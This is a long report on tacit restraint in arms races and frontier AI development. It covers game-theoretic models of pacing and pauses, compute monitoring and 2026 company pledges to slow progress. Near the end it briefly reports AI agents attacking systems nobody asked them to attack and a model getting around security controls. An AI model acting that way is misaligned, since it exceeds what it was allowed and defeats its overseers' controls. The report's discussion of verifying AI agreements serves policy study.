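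Gorbachev's quick reply does not show that Bush's offer changed what Gorbachev wanted. A coup had nearly removed him that August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and both governments were afraid of losing track of small, portable warheads. Each government may have preferred to withdraw them whatever the other did. If so, there was no prisoner's dilemma to overcome, and Bush's announcement helped with timing and domestic politics.

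### What cases chosen for their restraint can support

This section includes all three cases because restraint occurred in them, and it would have included them whether the cause was reciprocity, thrift or coincidence. The restraint itself is therefore not evidence for any particular explanation. *Deterrence and the Arms Race* criticizes the same error in thinking about nuclear war, where people find it "irresistible" to credit fear of retaliation whenever two powers stop short of fighting.

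Eisenhower's reaction to the November tests shows that a government can forgive an apparent breach and get restraint in return. The Soviet Union never made the cut that SALT II called for, which suggests that informal limits work best when they are close to existing plans. These cases show that restraint without a ratified treaty is possible and can last several years. They cannot show how often an offer of restraint succeeds, because that requires counting the failures too. In one failed attempt, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests after more than 18 months.

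In May 1955, the Soviet Union accepted much of what the Western powers had proposed on disarmament, including their ceilings on troop numbers. By September, the United States had put all its earlier proposals on hold. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 1990) uses this episode to examine tit-for-tat and GRIT, a plan for reducing tension through small concessions that each invite a reply. Both strategies assume that the other side would like a deal if it could trust its rival. From declassified American documents, Evangelista concluded that the United States did not want an agreement at the time, which made the game deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

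He also objected that tit-for-tat treats each state as a single player. The US State and Defense Departments disagreed about arms control in 1954 and 1955, and a concession that might have persuaded one could have alarmed the other. Fearon instead interprets this period as the United States holding out for better terms. Under either interpretation, a Soviet concession was unlikely to bring a matching American one then.

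Soviet officials had little chance of working this out. One of Evangelista's sources is a June 1955 memorandum giving the president the American defense secretary's views on disarmament. The Reagan administration refused to release much of it in 1982, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in July 1989, 34 years after the talks it concerned.

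## How slow detection limits restraint

A rival's motives can stay secret for decades without ruining a tacit bargain, provided its weapons come to light soon enough. How soon depends on what the rival gains in the meantime. Suppose A secretly arms, and B sees nothing for L periods and then arms for good. The payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, and for now there are no random errors. A gets 5 in each of the L periods and 1 in every later one, which averages 5(1 − δᴸ) + δᴸ over the whole future. Restraint averages 3. A therefore has no reason to cheat if

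δᴸ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The detection lag can be at most 3 periods at a discount factor of 0.8, 13 at 0.95 and 68 at 0.99. The limits in Fearon's bargaining model come from the same condition in continuous time.

A detection lag short enough to deter cheating can still leave a state with heavy losses if its rival cheats. With a lag of 13 periods, A gets 58.9 from cheating and 60 from restraint, so it does better to hold back. If A cheats anyway, B gets nothing for 13 periods and ends up with 10.3 in total, about half of what it would have had by arming from the start.

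The lag lasts until A stops profiting, so it includes the time B needs to build a response as well as the time it needs to notice. New kinds of weapons lengthen the lag, because B first has to work out how to copy or counter them. Majeski (1986), in *Technological Innovation and Cooperation in Arms Races*, studied how innovation affects tacit cooperation in an arms race modeled as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the running example, suppose a new weapon lets A get 2 instead of 1 even after B responds. The longest tolerable lag then falls from 13 periods to 7. If A gets 3 or more after B responds, no lag is short enough.

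Some experimental evidence supports the general point. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) describes work by Friedman and colleagues on a prisoner's dilemma in which players can change their choice at any moment. Players cooperated more as reaction times got shorter.

Three models from 2026 apply this reasoning to AI, where a developer's best system may exist for some time before outsiders see it.

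### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk λ per unit of time (the hazard) of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

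A firm's profit grows at rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at rate β for each unit of its rival's, with α larger than β. Firms discount the future at rate r.

Racing means developing at full speed whatever happens, while a firm that paces adjusts its speed to its position relative to its rival and to safety. If two pacing firms are level with each other and with safety, they advance together at speed g and run no risk. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, while the leader may go some distance beyond safety before it waits.

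With a constant hazard, there are three regions:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in all circumstances is not.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth both firms get when they both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this limit, both prefer to race. The upper limit is the growth a leader gives up by slowing to the speed of safety. If the hazard is above this limit, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival will not.

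These regions match the three patterns of preference from the start of the report. Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which put the limits at 0.5 and 1. Suppose two firms start level with each other and with safety, and each must choose once between full speed and the speed of safety. With time measured in years, the table gives the value of a firm's future profits as a multiple of its current yearly profit.

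| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Both pace | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both race | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Paces alone | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Pattern | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| Longest lag at which both can pace | None | 0.09 | 0.61 | No limit |

Two firms that are exactly level can get stuck in a race even at the highest hazard, because neither can reduce the risk by slowing down on its own.

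### How much delay pacing can survive

The last row of the table comes from a version of the model in which firms see each other's technology only when it reaches the market, a fixed time L after they develop it. Until then, the technology earns nothing and creates no risk. A firm that secretly switches to full speed therefore pulls ahead for a time L before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but it cannot go faster than full speed, so the cheater keeps a lead of (1 − g)L until a disaster ends the game.

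Let T be the payoff from racing alone, P from both pacing and R from both racing. With a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's condition for pacing to last simplifies to

e^(−cL) ≥ (T − P)/(T − R), where c = r + λ − α + βg.

This is the rule from the running example, with e^(−c) in place of the discount factor. At a hazard of 0.6, c is 2.1 and the right side is 0.83, so the lag can be at most 0.09. At a hazard of 0.9, c is 2.4 and the right side is 0.23, so the lag can be as long as 0.61. The lag can be seven times as long with the more dangerous technology because racing alone is barely better than pacing, so a cheater gains little from its head start.

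Faster safety research can have the same effect as faster detection. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the upper limit falls from 1 to 0.5. A hazard of 0.6 then exceeds the limit, so firms can keep pacing however long the lag is.

A lag of 0.09 is harder to convert into days, because one unit of time is however long a firm needs, at full speed, to gain one unit of capability. With α = 2, a unit of capability multiplies the firm's own profit by about 7.4 if its rival makes no progress. If gaining that unit takes a year, the two lags are about a month and about seven months. But r = 3 would then mean that a firm values next year's profit at only 5 percent of this year's. With a more ordinary discount rate of 10 percent a year, one unit of time would be 30 years and the lags would be 2.6 and 18 years, but full-speed development would raise profits by only about 7 percent a year.

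Neither version looks much like the AI industry, partly because the model requires r to exceed α − β to keep the value of a race finite, so its firms cannot be both patient and fast-growing. The direction of the results is more useful than the numbers.

Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company. Disclosure shortens the detection lag without requiring either firm to slow down first.

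### When a rival does not notice restraint

A state or firm can also hold back without its rival noticing. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms develops at full speed until it stops for good. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still developing. When a firm stops, its rival finds out after a random delay. The news is always true, but a firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still developing.

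In the main numerical example, the discount rate is 0.1, the hazard is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. If both firms stop now, each gets 10. If both race forever, each gets 1.18, and a firm that stops while its rival races forever gets 0.74. A firm that knows its rival has stopped prefers to stop too, so this is an assurance game. If news is instant and each firm is certain that the other is rational, both stop at once in every equilibrium.

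With delayed news, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium once the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. That threshold seems very high, since two racing firms would on average meet disaster after one unit. But the delays follow an exponential distribution, so even when the average is 15, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the news arrives before a disaster does. Stopping is worth so much if the rival follows that this small chance is enough to justify it. If the delay were always the same length, the threshold would be about 2.3 units. An average detection time can therefore be quite misleading about whether restraint is possible.

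The second half of the paper adds mistrust, the probability that the rival will never stop whatever it sees. There are three zones of trust. With an average delay of 2 units, the example gives these boundaries:

- **Low trust (mistrust above 0.91).** Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- **Medium trust (0.83 to 0.91).** Rational firms may both stop at the start, or may both race forever. Either is an equilibrium.
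- **High trust (below 0.83).** Stopping at the start is still an equilibrium, and two rational firms seldom race forever in any other. At a mistrust of 0.5, the chance is at most 4 percent.

Faster news does not help in all three, because it also reduces what a firm loses by letting the other go first. The next table shows a firm's expected payoffs when its mistrust is about 0.92, the level at which Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the effect.

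| Average delay | Stop, expecting a rational rival to stop too | Wait for news that the rival has stopped | Stop first, with the rival waiting for news | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When news of a rival's decision is slow, waiting for it is dangerous, so a firm that expects a rational rival to stop will stop as well. When the average delay falls to 1 unit, it is better to wait for proof that the rival has stopped than to stop. But stopping first is still worse than racing, so neither firm does it and both race until disaster. When the delay falls to 0.5, stopping first becomes better than racing because a rational rival will follow quickly. Early stopping is possible again, but one firm now has to stop before the other. In the example, early stopping disappears when the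 average delay drops below about 2.3 units and returns when it drops below about 0.56.

I would not put much weight on the particular range. A mistrust of 0.92 means thinking there is only an 8 percent chance that the rival would ever stop, and stopping is attractive at those odds only because joint stopping is more than eight times as valuable as a race in the example. More generally, a better detector can remove a reason to move first before it is good enough to make moving first safe.

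The result also depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. States can usually resume a suspended weapons program, so they have less to lose by stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper bound on how far the technology goes no longer holds if firms can restart. The threat of restarting could then sustain either earlier stopping or longer races.

### A pause with a shrinking response window

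*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) studies a negotiated pause between two countries, one of them ahead. It starts from Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier AI development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

In the baseline case, the follower is six months behind. If the leader paused and the follower did not, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less to borrow as it gets closer. The leader's response window, the period in which it can still respond usefully, is those 12 months minus the time it needs to restart.

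The time available to detect a secret program shrinks even if both countries comply. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the baseline, so a secret program that begins later has more of it to use. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it began a secret program at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 months if it began after two years, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

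A country's payoff is 2.5 if both sides keep to the pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and its rival does not respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A country whose rival is advancing does better by racing than by waiting, so its threat to restart after a discovery is credible.

Let q be the chance that the other side discovers a secret advance in time. Cheating does not pay if

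2.5 ≥ (1 − q) × 3.2 + q × 1.0,

which means that q must be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. A cheater hopes to gain 0.7 and risks losing 1.5, so the other side can deter it with odds well short of even. The same calculation with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 gives 50 percent.

Monitoring produces discoveries at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

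m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, this is 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average. Under an unwritten pause, each country would have to achieve the same rate with its own intelligence.

Each country must also be willing to pay for monitoring. Monitoring at rate m costs each of them 27m, and the pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level after 18.9 months. At month 24, the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost each of them more than it gains by pausing instead of racing.

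If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's model, this commitment lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the payoff from cooperating to about 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay for more monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

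| Change from the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much research capacity as the leader and borrows no ideas | Never starts |

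The figure of 31.8 months has a different meaning from the others. It marks the point at which the game no longer describes the situation, not a failure of monitoring. The planned pause is 36 months long, and by month 31.8 a secret program could no longer overtake the leader before the scheduled restart.

### Which of Gan's inputs are assumptions

Nearly all the inputs Gan uses to turn a shrinking window into a date for the end of cooperation are assumptions. He says there is no evidence to guide the values that the countries put on survival and on control of AI, and he also chose the development costs, the catastrophe probabilities and the cost of monitoring. The leader's 12-month window for responding to the follower comes from the model of AI progress, but he assumes that the follower's window for responding to the leader stays fixed at 12 months. If the follower's window also shrinks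 as computing power grows, and the leader needs a year's worth of full-speed progress to win, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

The model of AI progress also relies on assumptions. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are targets taken from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the growth rate of computing power is another chosen input. From these, the model computes how catch-up time changes during the pause.

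Whether a pause can be enforced depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. If both countries race, the risk is 40 percent in Gan's game but 80 percent in his simulation of the same scenario. At the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather let a cheating follower go ahead than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. A higher risk therefore gives both countries more reason to want a pause, but leaves neither able to enforce one at the beginning.

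In the baseline, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of AI first, in month 39.6. The game's payoffs therefore make sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to disable its rival's program. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating in this scenario, and its catch-up time no longer sets a deadline.

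Finally, deterring a cheater takes much less monitoring than stopping one. At the minimum rate of monitoring, 68 percent of secret advances would succeed. Reducing that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for. A government that thinks its rival might cheat even against its own interests would want far more protection than this agreement provides. Gan also acknowledges that his monitoring costs leave out the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which was Coe and Vaynman's concern.

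### Delay without false alarms

All three models include delay, but none includes false alarms.

| Model | What a rival learns late | How late | Can the news be false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | How capable the other firm is | A fixed lag | No |
| *Racing to Ruin* | That the other firm has stopped | A random delay | No |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | That the other country is secretly advancing | A random delay, useful only within the window | No |

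Adding false alarms would make Gan's dates considerably earlier. Suppose a false discovery has a 10 percent chance of ending a pause that both countries are keeping, leaving each with the race payoff of 1.0. Cooperation is then worth 2.35 instead of 2.5. That makes cheating more tempting and monitoring less worth paying for, so the countries need a window of 9.8 months instead of 6.9. Cooperation ends around month 8 instead of month 18.9.

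In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that wrongly heard that its rival had stopped would stop for good while the rival kept racing.

False alarms also give a government or firm a reason to delay its response, because waiting lets it collect more evidence. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and in Gan's model, evidence is always right, so there is no reason to wait once it arrives. Under the harsh rule of arming forever after a public alarm, restraint is worth only about 26 to each state when they judge each other every year, but about 53 when they judge each other every four years on the average of four estimates. Under the four-year rule, a state still gains nothing by cheating in some or all of the four years.

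Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers proved a related result for rivals who observe each other with a lag. As *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* explains, such rivals can still cooperate if they wait long enough before responding. But this wait counts toward the longest lag at which restraint can last. A state that can tolerate 13 years of undetected cheating can take four of them to check its evidence. Gan's two countries have a window of 12 months that is already shrinking, and each month they take to confirm an alarm leaves them less time to respond.

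## What rivals can see of an AI compute buildup

A government can start tracking a rival's AI program by looking at its computing power, or "compute", because large amounts are hard to hide. Training a leading AI model and running it for customers takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, which need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Analysts usually measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would match its peak speed.

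Outsiders can often estimate the number of chips a rival has installed to within a factor of two. They know less about whether those chips are training new models, running research experiments or serving customers. They know even less about how efficient the rival's algorithms are, and least about how capable its unreleased models are.

### Construction and power

AI chips give off so much heat that their cooling equipment usually extends outside the building. Epoch AI, a research organization, counts the cooling units and fans in satellite images and calculates how much power the chips inside could draw. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Errors can be larger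 if analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the error because no building of that size could use so much power, but they might have accepted a more plausible figure.

Construction gives rivals plenty of warning. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, crews began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. It is harder to tell when a building starts up. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on clues such as blurred fan blades and parked cars. On May 12, 2026, it put the campus at 41,000 H100-equivalents, with another building almost complete. By August 18 that building was running and the total was 81,000, so capacity had roughly doubled within 14 weeks. A government with its own satellites can check the site more often.

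Even an exact figure for power leaves the number and type of chips uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Horinger has 170 MW for its computers, but Huawei's chips do less work per watt than H100s, so an analyst who assumed the site used H100s would overestimate its compute by roughly half. The report also says that performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year. An owner who replaced old chips with ones two years newer could therefore get about 2.6 times the compute from the same power, without a new building.

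Satellites also miss sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that large data centers are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller ones are much harder to tell from ordinary commercial buildings, and their electricity use resembles that of many other customers.

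### Chips made, sold and smuggled

Analysts can also count chips as companies make and sell them. One firm, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory those chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced about 78 percent of the world's AI chips to the companies that own them. The figures can be quite recent. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an estimate of Broadcom's quarterly shipments of Google-designed chips that was published five weeks after the quarter ended.

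The count is much less certain for China, which gets chips through several channels. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Channel | Central estimate | 90 percent range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
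| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Chips abroad, rented over the internet | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 3.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million | 7.0 |

The estimate for legal sales has the narrowest range because these sales appear in the accounts of Nvidia and its competitor AMD. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute China's AI companies would need for their models, also came to about 2.8 million. Customs data offer another check. Without rented chips, the total in the table is about 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the 20 million that Epoch AI had counted worldwide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China. The agreement is encouraging, but the figures aren't fully independent because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI.

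Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for smuggling alone by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI guessed that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling comes to light, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, the known cases would imply a total of 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 3 million at 10 percent. A separate estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells, gave a central figure of 700,000 with a tenfold range.

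Evidence of smuggling also tends to arrive late. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after a single criminal case, in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Some of the servers allegedly reached China in April and May 2025, long before the charges became public. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI pointed out this gap in September 2026, when some of the shipments were more than two years old.

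### Company spending

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All five publish their capital spending every quarter. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion, including the buildings, so a rival can roughly estimate a company's capacity from its spending.

Budgets and building permits also help with forecasting, where many American estimates of Soviet missiles went wrong. But companies change their plans. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, so a rival that had counted the planned buildings would have expected them too soon.

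Spending figures are less useful for identifying who will use the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. They rent them from companies such as Amazon and Oracle, often under secret terms, so an analyst can know what a data center cost without knowing whose models run there.

### What the chips are doing

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that the chips would answer users' requests and that the company had no current plans to train models on them, according to TechNode (2026). A satellite image could show whether the building is finished but not how DeepSeek intends to use the chips. DeepSeek could also switch them to training later without new construction.

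*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), treats hidden data centers and undeclared uses of known ones as separate problems. Measuring a site's power draw can help distinguish training from serving customers, but only coarsely. The paper presents satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger methods, which include monitoring devices attached to the chips, interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers. Much of the necessary technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is fairly optimistic that states could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. But that effort would include installing special hardware inside the data centers, which a state cannot do in a rival's country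 without permission.

Rented chips are hard to monitor even for the country that hosts them. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute served firms based in China, and none would say.

H100-equivalents, the usual unit for measuring compute, can also mislead because they compare chips by raw calculating speed. That speed matters most for training, whereas serving customers depends heavily on memory. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving customers. Epoch AI found that the worldwide capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

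### Algorithms and unreleased models

A developer that finds a more efficient algorithm gets more from the chips it already has, without any physical change that a rival could photograph. Outsiders usually learn about such gains only when a model comes out. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in 2026, Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, judged that the company was competing directly with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources". A rival that had ranked developers by their chips would have placed Moonshot much too low. Sytsma (2026) also explains in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once somebody has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as algorithms and hardware improve. A chip count that reassured rivals last year may therefore no longer do so, even if it hasn't changed.

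Released models are the best public evidence of what a developer can do. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, while the best American models are closed and available only through their developers. In mid-2026, the best open-weight model matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on a general index of benchmarks, according to the online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Earlier that year, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months on its own general index. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months. Outsiders can test both sets of models themselves, but the estimated lag can still double depending on which ability they test.

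They cannot test unreleased models, so none of these estimates includes them. Suppose an American company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it. A Chinese open-weight model that is three months behind the best public American model is then seven months behind the best American model of any kind. But if the Chinese company also has an unreleased model that is three months ahead of its public one, the real gap is four months. Each government would need to know the other side's release schedule to work out the real gap.

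Baker and colleagues point out that a new model's effects on the economy or science may appear later if its developer uses it only internally, for instance to do AI research. Even with access to the model, a rival could not be sure what it can do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

### How the errors combine

Suppose A wants to know how much B is putting into training new models. A multiplies its estimates of B's chips, the share of them used for training and the efficiency of B's algorithms. Each estimate has a 90 percent range. ChinaTalk's range for China's chips is roughly a factor of 1.6 in either direction. Suppose, for illustration, that the other two ranges are a factor of 2 in either direction and that the errors are independent. Because the quantities multiply, the logarithms of the factors combine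 like ordinary random errors:

combined factor = exp(√((ln 1.6)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2)²)) ≈ 3.0.

A's estimate of B's training effort could therefore be too high or too low by a factor of three. If A could count B's chips perfectly, that factor would fall only to 2.7. Better satellites would improve this estimate only slightly, and A would learn more from one well-placed source at B's leading AI company.

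A good chip count is still useful because it lets A put an upper limit on what B could be doing. If B has 100,000 chips, it cannot be running a training program that needs a million, whatever its intentions. As algorithms improve, B could do more with the same chips, so A would have to keep revising the limit.

### Compute compared with missiles

An article in War on the Rocks, a security policy magazine, calls compute monitoring "moderately transparent" because data centers and their power supplies are visible. It draws a lesson from the 1963 test ban, which left out underground tests because only inspectors could have verified them. Rivals can see a large data center being built, much as they could detect a bomb test in the atmosphere, but they would need inspectors to check whether its chips were being used for a secret purpose, as with underground tests.

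The biggest difference from missiles is that companies own most of the compute and sell it to ordinary customers. A new missile silo is evidence of at least some military purpose because silos have no commercial use, but a country with a thriving AI industry would build new data centers anyway. By Bayes' rule, seeing one should hardly change a rival's mistrust, since a peaceful state is almost as likely to build it as a hostile state is. Averch described the same problem with the Soviet Union's replacement of its early missiles, but that replacement would eventually have ended, while demand for AI may keep growing for many years.

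Rapid growth makes it hard to tell how much building is normal. Suppose China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents were expected to grow 2.6 times in a year, in line with compute worldwide, to 7.3 million. If commercial demand alone could plausibly produce growth of 2 to 3.2 times, it could bring the total to anywhere from 5.6 to 9 million. Either a chatbot boom or a secret government program could then push the total 1.7 million above the forecast. American officials could raise a false alarm by treating the extra chips as strategic, or miss a government program by dismissing them as commercial.

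False alarms are also likely when companies announce more than they build, or when analysts take a chip's advertised performance at face value. ChinaTalk warns that Chinese chips may not perform as well as their makers say. Its total also includes chips that have since burned out, and such estimates count some smuggled chips on the basis of allegations that no court has confirmed.

Rivals are likely to miss a buildup when a state gets its compute from smuggled or rented chips, from upgrades inside existing buildings or from many small sites. Growth also makes old counts too low. If a stock grows 2.6 times a year, a count that was accurate six months ago is now 38 percent too low. For a missile force growing by 10 percent a year, it would be only about 5 percent too low. Analysts can correct for expected growth, but then they are relying on a forecast. Growth also shortens the response window,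 as it does in Gan's model.

The United States and China are likely to make different mistakes about each other. American companies publish their accounts, and many local governments post building and air-quality permits online, so Chinese analysts can count American chips fairly well. They will see an enormous buildup, since about 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States, but they cannot easily tell how much of it has a purpose beyond serving customers. This makes them especially prone to false alarms, though they could still miss a secret use of chips they have counted or an advance in an unreleased American model.

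American analysts are more likely to miss a buildup of chips. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned sites because they had too little information. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) adds that the American agency responsible for catching chip smugglers is underfunded. But American researchers can download China's best open-weight models and measure what the models can do and how much compute they need to run.

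An American official who knows that the counts are lower bounds will want to add an allowance for undiscovered chips. Adding too much will give the estimate the upward bias that does so much damage in Downs and Rocke's simulation. Based on Epoch AI's range for smuggling, the right allowance for undiscovered smuggled chips could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 16 times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus.

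## Restraint without a treaty in AI development

Rivals can count AI chips more easily than they can observe anything else about each other's AI programs. But in 2026, AI companies offered restraint in how they train, use and release models, and outsiders can see little of that.

### What the companies offered

In July, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The statement did not commit their employers to anything. According to the statement, every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, a situation that could be either a prisoner's dilemma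 or an assurance game.

On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

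Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed within hours (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*), but endorsements like these don't bind anyone.

On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation and described further steps Anthropic was taking. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). The table lists what the two companies said they had done, drawing on Gibson, Lotz and the itemized account in Parekh's *AI* (2026).

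| Step | Stated reason | What a rival could see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model (September) | Stronger safeguards | The late launch |
| OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models (September) | A model had got around security controls | Little |
| Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators | Outside checks on its safety practices | Whatever the evaluators publish |
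| Anthropic put off its next large training run from November to January at the earliest | Better security and alignment | Little |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Slower self-improvement of AI | Nothing |
| Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse needed work | The missing releases |

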